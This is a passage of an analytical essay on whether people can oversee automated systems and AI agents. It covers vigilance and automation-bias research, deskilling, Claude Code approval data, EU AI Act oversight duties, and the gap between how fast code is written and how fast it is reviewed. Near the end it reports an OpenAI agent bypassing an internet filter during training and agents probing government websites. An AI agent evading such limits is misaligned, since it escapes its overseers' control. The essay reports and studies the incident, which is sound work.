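loss per failure = loss per minute × minutes until someone stops it.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute during 45 minutes of faulty trading. If an accounts office had misfiled invoices for that long, a clerk might have needed an afternoon to correct them. At Knight, even an overseer who understood the fault and stopped it within five minutes would have let through about $50 million in losses, assuming they built up evenly.

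More people watching the screens would therefore have been only a partial remedy. An automatic limit that blocked new orders once the firm had too much money at risk would have been better, and the Commission found that Knight lacked adequate controls of this kind. People still have to choose such a limit and check that it works, but they can do so before trading starts, when they have time to think. As machinery gets faster and more valuable, oversight has to rely more on steering, such as setting these limits, and less on monitoring.

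### Fewer overseers and larger failures

Capital intensity can thus lower the supervision needed per unit of output while raising the loss per failure. Whether the combination is safer depends on how often failures happen:

loss per unit of output = failures per unit of output × loss per failure.

If new machinery makes failures a tenth as common but five times as costly, total losses halve. If each failure is twenty times as costly, total losses double, even though the firm has fewer failures to handle and perhaps fewer supervisors to pay.

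There is fairly good evidence that capital-intensive work needs less supervision. A conventional taxi needs a driver at all times, while Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars. Woodward's figures also support this if process workers produced a few times as much as workers in mass production, though the Durham mines show that the reduction depends on how managers organise the work.

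However, the count of remote assistants leaves out hotline staff, incident managers and the people who collect stranded cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals during the San Francisco blackout. It also reports that city officials and Waymo agreed at a March 2026 hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars. Some of the supervision Waymo saved had shifted to firefighters and police officers, whom the city pays.

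The evidence for larger losses is weaker. Losses do add up when many machines share a fault, and Knight shows how large one loss can be. But Knight, Wuhan and the San Francisco blackout are well known because they went badly, so they can't show whether the average failure causes a larger loss in firms with more capital per worker. To find out, researchers would need records of both small and large failures from firms that do similar work with different amounts of capital. California already collects some of these records for robotaxis, but Waymo treats its regular stoppage reports as confidential, so San Francisco can't see where each car stopped or for how long.

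## Do people stay able to check a system that is usually right?

The calculations of how many robots or software agents one person can oversee assume that the person stays alert and still knows how to do the work. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the pessimists cite, gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. It is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where computers handled routine control and operators stepped in when something went wrong.

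Her argument starts with the designer. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, and the operator gets whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. That usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge explained why both are hard for someone who no longer runs the plant:

1. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
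2. A computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, even though the firm may have bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.
3. Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.
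4. Taking over also requires practice. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and she has to take over just when it is behaving strangely.

Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person, may need the most spending on training.

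Bainbridge argued mostly from how industrial plants work. Her reasons involve losses of attention, awareness of the situation, and skill, but she didn't measure how large these losses are. Attention can lapse within half an hour. Awareness fades once operators stop controlling the process, and they may need a quarter of an hour or more to rebuild it. Skill usually fades over a much longer time. A break restores attention but not skill. Operators can restore skill through practice, but they still need to find out what the plant is currently doing.

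### Attention and rare errors

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Software that makes fewer errors may therefore make each remaining error harder for a person to catch.

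Researchers disagree about why this happens. An early explanation was that people learn to expect nothing and so lean towards answering "absent". Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether people miss targets because their minds wander. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for others. After one in four displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group.

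The best remedy for an employer depends on which explanation is right. Shorter shifts and more varied work should help if people's minds wander, but rest will help less if they have learnt to expect nothing. The new result needs repeating, because it relies on people's reports of their own thoughts and only 27 of the 60 searched for the rarer target.

When targets are rare, people answer faster and miss some of them by pressing the wrong key out of habit. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people caught many of these misses when they could correct their last answer. This is a reason to give people who approve a software agent's requests a short time to change their answer before the action takes effect, though a delay won't help with errors they never saw.

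Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed more of the rarer targets, and describes the effect as stubborn. But searching a picture is different from checking an invoice. A clerk who compares each total with an order form is following a procedure, which may protect her from her own expectations as long as she keeps to it.

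These experiments varied how often a target appeared but not how much people trusted a machine. People who oversee software have another reason to look less closely, because the software has been reliable. Researchers call this tendency automation complacency.

### Losing track of the work

A person can be alert and still not know what is going on. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who have become so distant from code written by software agents that they struggle to find and fix even simple problems in it.

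*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation, which range from software that gathers or organises information to software that recommends an action or carries it out. More automation improved performance and reduced people's workload as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation coped worse and knew less about the situation. These losses were most likely when the software went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

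By that standard, software that highlights unusual invoices is less likely to reduce the clerk's awareness than software that marks each one "pay" or "reject". Most software agents go much further, choosing actions and carrying them out.

The pattern may be weaker in real workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator and didn't find the pattern. Trained crews who know their plant may keep track of it better than volunteers who have just learnt a task.

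How much a loss of awareness matters depends on how long the work can wait. Bainbridge thought a person could still take over a process that can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. An accounts clerk usually has time to catch up because the office can hold its payments until the next day, but Knight Capital's staff did not have enough time.

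### Skill after months with AI

The best-known recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients during the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients during the three months after.

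A fall of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study compared two periods, so other changes between them could have contributed, such as in the mix of patients or the number of examinations each doctor had to do. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Unless the software made doctors worse even while they were using it, something else had probably changed too.

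Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and so searched less actively when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work.

All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study can't show what happens to people who learn with the software from the start. Similarly, the operators Bainbridge wrote about had run plants by hand before automation, and she reported a concern that automated systems relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or else practise on a simulator. However, nobody can program a simulator with unforeseen faults.

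### When the software answers first

Software agents usually present a finished answer, and people tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. This tendency, called automation bias, can affect even alert, informed and skilled people, because a suggestion changes what they look for.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half got sound advice throughout, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them,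 the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those cases.

The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. The advice contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a system that is usually right would make. If errors were rarer, the average score would suffer less, but doctors might trust the advice more and miss a larger share of the errors.

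### Would a less reliable AI keep people working?

If reliable software makes people careless, a firm might do better with worse software. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when this would be true. In their model a firm has to choose a project, and at first nobody knows which one is good:

1. An AI finds the best project for the firm with probability *E*. Otherwise it finds nothing.
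2. An employee can also investigate and succeeds with probability *e*. A higher *e* takes more effort, which she dislikes.
3. If she succeeds, she proposes the project that suits her best, which is worth a fraction *α* of the best project to the firm.
4. If the AI has the final say, her proposal counts only when the AI has found nothing. The more reliable the AI, the less reason she has to investigate.

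As a share of the best project's value, the firm can expect to gain

*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α*.

With the simplest assumption about the cost of effort, the employee's chance of success is *e* = 1 − *E*. If her favourite project is worth 90% as much to the firm as the best one, the firm's gain falls before it rises:

| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Chance that the employee succeeds | Firm's expected gain |
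|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 75% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 75% | 25% | 81% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

In this example, the firm should use the AI only if it is more than about 89% reliable. But if the employee's favourite project were worth at most half as much as the best one, every improvement in the AI would help the firm.

Athey and colleagues show that the firm always prefers a better AI if the employee's interests are far enough from its own, or if her effort doesn't fall much as the AI improves. It may prefer a worse AI only when her choices are valuable, her effort falls a lot as the AI improves, and the AI is still well short of perfect. If the firm gives her the final say, she works harder, because her findings count whether or not the AI finds anything. In one extension of the model, the firm may prefer an AI whose recommendations she dislikes,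 because she then investigates to avoid them.

The model leaves out two things that matter for oversight. In its basic version, the AI never gives a confident wrong answer, so the employee fills gaps rather than catching errors. The firm in the model also can't pay her for effort. An employer that plants known errors and rewards people for finding them might be able to use the better software without losing their effort.

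Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications for a programming job. They chose whom to interview based only on applicants' mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision as right or wrong. He randomly gave recruiters perfect predictions, an AI that was right 85% of the time, one that was right 75%, or no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it first and could earn a bonus for accurate decisions.

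The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI. It covers the 32 applications that followed the practice round.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the worse AI clearly spent longer on each application, but the evidence that they also made better decisions is weak. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, those with the worse AI scored 0.2 points higher, a borderline result (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

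Popular accounts have made the result sound stronger. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with the high-quality AI did about two points better than those without AI, though this difference could also be chance.

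The theory is harder to reconcile with the comparison between the recruiters and the AI on its own. The better AI was right 85% of the time, so recruiters who fell asleep at the wheel and accepted every recommendation would also have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters who used it were right only about 74% of the time, so they must have overruled more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Even the recruiters with perfect predictions, who had read that these were right in more than 99% of cases, rejected 15% of them.

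Dell'Acqua's model assumes that someone who makes an effort always decides correctly, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Deliberately buying worse software makes sense only if attentive people can correct enough of its errors. A firm that wanted only accurate predictions of maths ability would have done best to use the 85%-accurate AI without recruiters. The task also took only about an hour, so the experiment can't show how attention or skill changes over months.

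### When weaker checking still means fewer errors

Even a reviewer with time to look at every item can get worse at checking while the work gets better. Suppose software improves so that 1,000 items contain 10 errors instead of 100, and she starts to miss 30% of them instead of 7%. Only 3 errors escape instead of 7. The miss rates are those from the search for tools, which makes this an illustration rather than a forecast. The calculation is

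escaped errors = number of items × error rate × miss rate.

If output stays the same, fewer errors escape review whenever the error rate falls by a larger factor than the reviewer's miss rate rises. A reviewer who used to miss 7% of errors can miss at most 100%, which is about 14 times her old rate. If software cuts the error rate by more than that factor, fewer errors will escape even if she stops checking. If it cuts the error rate tenfold, more errors will escape only if she misses more than 70% of them.

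People can miss that many. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The table applies the miss rate for the rarer items to the example and adds two other ways the gain can disappear.

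| | Items | Errors | Share missed | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| Better software | 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Better software, reviewer misses far more | 1,000 | 10 | 73% | about 7 |
| Better software, ten times the output | 10,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Software gets worse again, reviewer doesn't recover | 1,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 |

Counting errors also leaves out how much each one costs. Suppose that 99 of the original 100 errors cost £20 each and the other is a fraudulent payment of £50,000. With a 7% miss rate, the expected loss is about £3,600. The new software removes 90 of the small errors but not the fraud, which is unlike any it has processed before. With a 30% miss rate, the expected loss is then about £15,000. Fewer than half as many errors escape, but the expected loss is about four times as large. To bring the loss back to £3,600,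 the software would also have to prevent about three-quarters of such frauds.

A firm in this position shouldn't rely on the reviewer to notice the one fraudulent payment. If a rule sent every payment above £10,000 to a second person, that person would check far fewer payments, and the fraud would be less rare among them. The rule takes some time to apply, but it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert through the other invoices.

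### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence on how people oversee a software agent in ordinary use. Its programming tool, Claude Code, asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Among people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, where no action needs the user's approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the software more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the software), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

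Anthropic uses these figures to argue against compulsory approvals. The rise in interruptions counts against the simplest account of complacency, in which people turn off the prompts and stop looking.

But interruptions are an imperfect sign of monitoring. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the software was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. If the mix was the same for everyone, interruptions for context or corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%, and only some of those would have been for errors.

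Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who kept using the tool, so they may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. If so, experience changed them less than the comparison suggests.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the software's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that staff got better results while needing to step in less. This fits the optimists' view well if Claude, which classified the sessions, correctly judged which ones succeeded. But staff may have intervened less partly because they had stopped noticing problems, since a session can look successful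 despite a subtle bug.

The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. More experienced users interrupted more often per turn than newer users, while interventions per session fell over time at one company.

Oversight also seems to decrease as the work gets harder. Among customers who build their own tools on Claude, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so part of the difference may be unavoidable.

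None of these figures measures how many errors users catch. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns might be stopping nearly every serious mistake or very few. Anthropic could learn more by comparing the bugs that later turn up in code from sessions with and without auto-approval, on tasks of similar difficulty.

### What the law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including software for screening job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence,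 training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

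Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. The doctors in Pakistan had received 20 hours of AI training, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Article 14 is also loose enough that a developer might claim to have met this part of it with just a warning on the screen and a page in the manual.

Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies make things worse, because a human overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

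Some replies accept much of Green's evidence but not his conclusion that oversight rules are mostly a false comfort. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that oversight can work if overseers have the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions and the right intentions. Tired reviewers who approve whatever they see lack control over their own actions, a problem employers can address. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes institutional rules that assume overseers will sometimes fail and have others check on them. This is close to Green's remedy, but Laux applies it within the AI Act rather than as an alternative to oversight rules.

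Another defence is that human overseers serve purposes besides catching errors. A rejected applicant may want someone who can hear an appeal and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Green's demand for evidence would still improve the rule by making employers say which purpose the overseer serves. On Dell'Acqua's figures, a firm that gave its recruiters the 85% AI could claim at most a slight improvement over recruiters working alone. It couldn't claim that the recruiters made the AI more accurate, so it would have to justify their role on other grounds.

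## Does checking keep up with output?

A reviewer who stays alert and skilled can still run out of time. When software produces more work than she can check, her employer can hire more reviewers, make each check quicker, hold some work back, or release some of it unchecked. The choice depends partly on how much checking costs compared with doing the work.

### Two costs and four zones

Catalini and colleagues built their model around those two costs. In its simplest version,

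cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power.

A firm automates a task when this cost is lower than the wage of a person who could do it. Finding out whether the result is right has a separate cost:

cost to check = checker's wage × time until the outcome is clear ÷ checker's experience.

A programmer can learn of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was worth backing. Experience makes checking cheaper because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting. A firm pays for a check only if it costs less than the firm's budget for checking that task.

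Suppose a person costs £30 for any task and the checking budget is £10. Four tasks could then fall into the model's four zones:

| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to check | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | £1 | £2 | Safe industrial |
| Choose a supplier for ten years | £5 | £80 | Runaway risk |
| Unload a delivery | £80 | £2 | Human artisan |
| Settle a feud between departments | £200 | £500 | Pure tacit |

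This firm automates the first two tasks but can afford to check only the first. People keep doing the other two.

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that software can do affordably minus the share that people can affordably check. The verifiable share is the share that meets both conditions. In the example, both shares are 50%, so the gap is zero. But the verifiable share is only 25%, which means half of the automated tasks go unchecked. They acknowledge that tasks in the artisan zone can offset the gap in this way, and that the danger comes from the runaway risk zone.

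Now suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper. Software can do all four tasks for less than £30, so the gap grows to 50 percentage points. The verifiable share also doubles, to 50%, because it is easy to check whether someone has unloaded a delivery. Here, cheaper computing increases both checked and unchecked work.

### What if checking gets cheaper too?

Catalini and colleagues conclude that the gap between what software can do and what people can check will keep widening. It follows mathematically from their model that, as computing power grows without limit, software can eventually do every task for less than a person's wage. But they assume the limit on the share that people can check, by holding constant both the checking budget and the time until outcomes become clear, and by tying experience to the hours in a human life.

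If better tools also made checking ten times cheaper, checking the choice of supplier would cost £8 and the gap in the example would shrink from 50 points to 25. If checking became sixty times cheaper, the gap would close. The equations don't determine which cost falls faster, and Catalini and colleagues themselves show that quicker feedback, more practice or a bigger checking budget would expand what people can check.

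Their definitions also make human checking look slow. Once a machine can perform a check, such as a unit test, they count it as execution. Human checking then includes only what machines can't yet do, which will always be the slow part. The amount of checking left for people is a better guide to whether they can keep up.

Checking may nearly keep up with output in some fields. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematics, where people can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how the software found it. Records that nobody can secretly alter would also make it easier to establish which system did a piece of work and who approved it. Firms can have AI do the checking too, though Catalini and colleagues warn that it may miss the same errors as the AI that did the work.

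The formula for checking costs may also exaggerate how much human time long projects need. An expert who approves a ten-year supply contract doesn't spend ten years checking it. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because someone is answerable for the result throughout. But that is a cost of bearing risk, which a firm with enough money could cover without employing more experts.

Tools that record what software agents do seem further advanced than tools that check it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about software agents and the programs that run them. Of these, 37 clearly showed that the agents' actions were recorded, but only six clearly showed where someone or something could stop an action, and only four clearly showed whether the checker was independent of the agent. Companies may have controls that they don't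 describe in public, so these numbers don't show how common the controls are. A log reduces the work of checking only if someone can use it to find errors quickly.

### Where the next checkers will come from

If software does the work that beginners used to practise on, fewer people may later be able to check that work. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop.

In the model, experience grows with the time people spend doing or practising the work, and fades at a constant rate. It settles at

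experience = (time doing the work + time practising) ÷ rate of loss.

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and their experience fades by 10% a year. Experience then settles at 5 units. If software takes over three-quarters of the routine work, experience eventually falls to 2 units, and each check takes two and a half times as much effort. It takes about seven years for half of this decline to happen. To prevent it, people would have to spend 40% of their time practising instead of 10%.

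This result assumes the checker's wage stays constant. In an extension of the model, Catalini and colleagues let pay rise faster than experience, so an expert's check costs more than a beginner's. Losing experts would then make checking cheaper under this formula, but only because the formula omits the errors that beginners miss.

The evidence so far is mostly about jobs. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where people mainly used AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. Fewer junior jobs today could mean fewer experienced checkers in ten years, but neither figure measures the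 ability to check work, and some of the people who would have taken those jobs may be learning elsewhere.

Catalini and colleagues describe Matt Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which robots left trainee surgeons with less of the practice they needed. The trainees had to pick up skills through "shadow learning", outside the usual training. The study supports the worry that automation can take practice away, but it also suggests that some trainees will find other ways to get it.

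### When checking sets the pace

A firm that insists on checking everything will never build up unchecked work, but its output will be limited. Suppose checking takes 10% of the time needed for a piece of work and nobody can speed it up. If software makes the other 90% *s* times faster,

increase in output = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ *s*).

| How much faster the rest becomes | Increase in output | Share of working time spent checking |
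|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 92% |
| No limit | 10 times | 100% |

Output can rise at most tenfold, and at that point people spend all their time checking. This is the same limit as in Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich of deciding, building and delivering. The limit depends on how thoroughly the firm checks. If each check took half as long, output could rise twentyfold. If people checked one item in ten, it could rise a hundredfold, but they would miss most of the errors in the other nine.

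Economists call a task that holds back the rest of production a weak link. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which every task is essential, so even an infinite amount of most tasks yields only finite output. How much the scarcest task limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, no amount of one task can fully make up for a lack of another.

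Here is a version of their formula with just two tasks. If human checking makes up 10% of the original cost and stays fixed while everything else becomes unlimited,

largest possible increase in output = 10^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* is the elasticity. At 0.5, output can rise tenfold, as in the previous calculation, though for a different reason. There, people moved from other work into checking. Here, the amount of checking stays fixed and each item gets less of it. At an elasticity of 0.25, output can only rise to about 2.2 times its original level.

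When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, their simulated growth rate reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that AI makes the whole economy advance like the computer industry, simulated incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back total output. These results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks had been automated in the past by asking ChatGPT's research tool. Their model covers every kind of task, so it can't show that checking is the weakest link.

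### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for weak links in programming. They relate their model to work by Gans and Goldfarb and others on how automating one task affects connected tasks. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, they matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar person in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to software agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, which others can review first.

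| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do after the code is written, including review. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows.

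Part of the pattern may instead come from measuring output by counting releases. A team that releases a new version every month can put three times as much code into each one without releasing more often. The count would then understate the increase in output and make people look like more of a bottleneck than they are.

Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications grew, but their total use in the first three months didn't. This makes it less likely that the release counts hide a large gain for users. The extra applications may not have been very good, or people may not have found them yet. The study doesn't directly measure software quality, and it doesn't record how carefully anyone reviewed the code.

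### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI tools, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends.

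Authored pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. The more cautious estimate of AI's own contribution is about 1.5 times, because other things also changed over the period. Review changed too:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
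| Automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before. The company's total grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, so on these percentages the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. But the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times what it had been, and each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

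Careful human review did not get faster either. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the increase. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers.

There is fairly good evidence that code quality did not fall suddenly. The number of reverts, which undo earlier changes, rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level per developer, but output rose faster, so reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the comparison also showed that they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature.

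It is weaker evidence that the remaining review works well. A stable merge rate shows little if reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts, like Google's rollbacks, capture only the problems someone has noticed, and a security flaw or a tangled design might not appear for years. The low revert rate could mean that automated reviewers had replaced people successfully, that AI wrote better code, or that human reviewers had never caught many serious bugs. He and colleagues had no defect or incident records that could distinguish between these explanations. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, which makes its gains unusually favourable.

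Public projects show a similar mix. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for AI-assisted ones was about eight percentage points lower. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for heavily automated contributors, the rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so they may have been people who seldom waited for a review anyway.

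*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by software agents in popular projects had no recorded review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Both findings can be true if a few projects produce most of the unreviewed code. For example, if nine projects each review all ten of their pull requests and a tenth reviews none of its 200, 69% of pull requests go unreviewed even though the typical project reviews everything.

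The projects that merged work without review seemed to choose what to skip. They left 69% of software agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. If bug fixes are riskier, this is how the optimists would allocate human attention. But it would be a poor choice if the projects also relied on the tests to catch bad fixes.

### Holding work back

An organisation whose checkers can't keep up could release less. Catalini and colleagues propose a limit that a firm could set in advance:

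most it can release = harmful work it will tolerate ÷ (share unchecked × share of unchecked work that goes wrong).

Suppose an accounts office will tolerate 20 harmful errors a month, half of its work goes unchecked, and 2% of unchecked items contain a harmful error. It can release 2,000 items a month. If better tools reduce the unchecked share to a quarter, it can release 4,000. But to calculate these limits, the office needs to know the error rate in unchecked work, and it can only find that out by checking some of it.

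On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI software agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. In early October it was unclear whether it had resumed.

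OpenAI paused because software had escaped its limits, not because unread work had piled up. But it faced a similar choice, and gave up some output because it couldn't be sure what its agents would do. Pausing helps only if the firm uses the time to improve its controls. In August OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the chatbot incident still happened the following month.

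### Releasing work unchecked

Holding work back costs the firm money, while the harm from unchecked work may fall on other people. Suppose checking a month's work costs £20,000 and prevents £50,000 of harm, so the checks are worth doing overall. A firm that would pay for only 30% of that harm would spend £20,000 to save £15,000, so it makes more money by skipping the checks. It has a financial reason to check only if it would pay for more than 40% of the harm.

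Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, since damage to one link can do serious harm. For example, someone who used AI to break into a financial system wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to automate. A firm that skips a check because it limits output could create this kind of risk for everyone who depends on its software.

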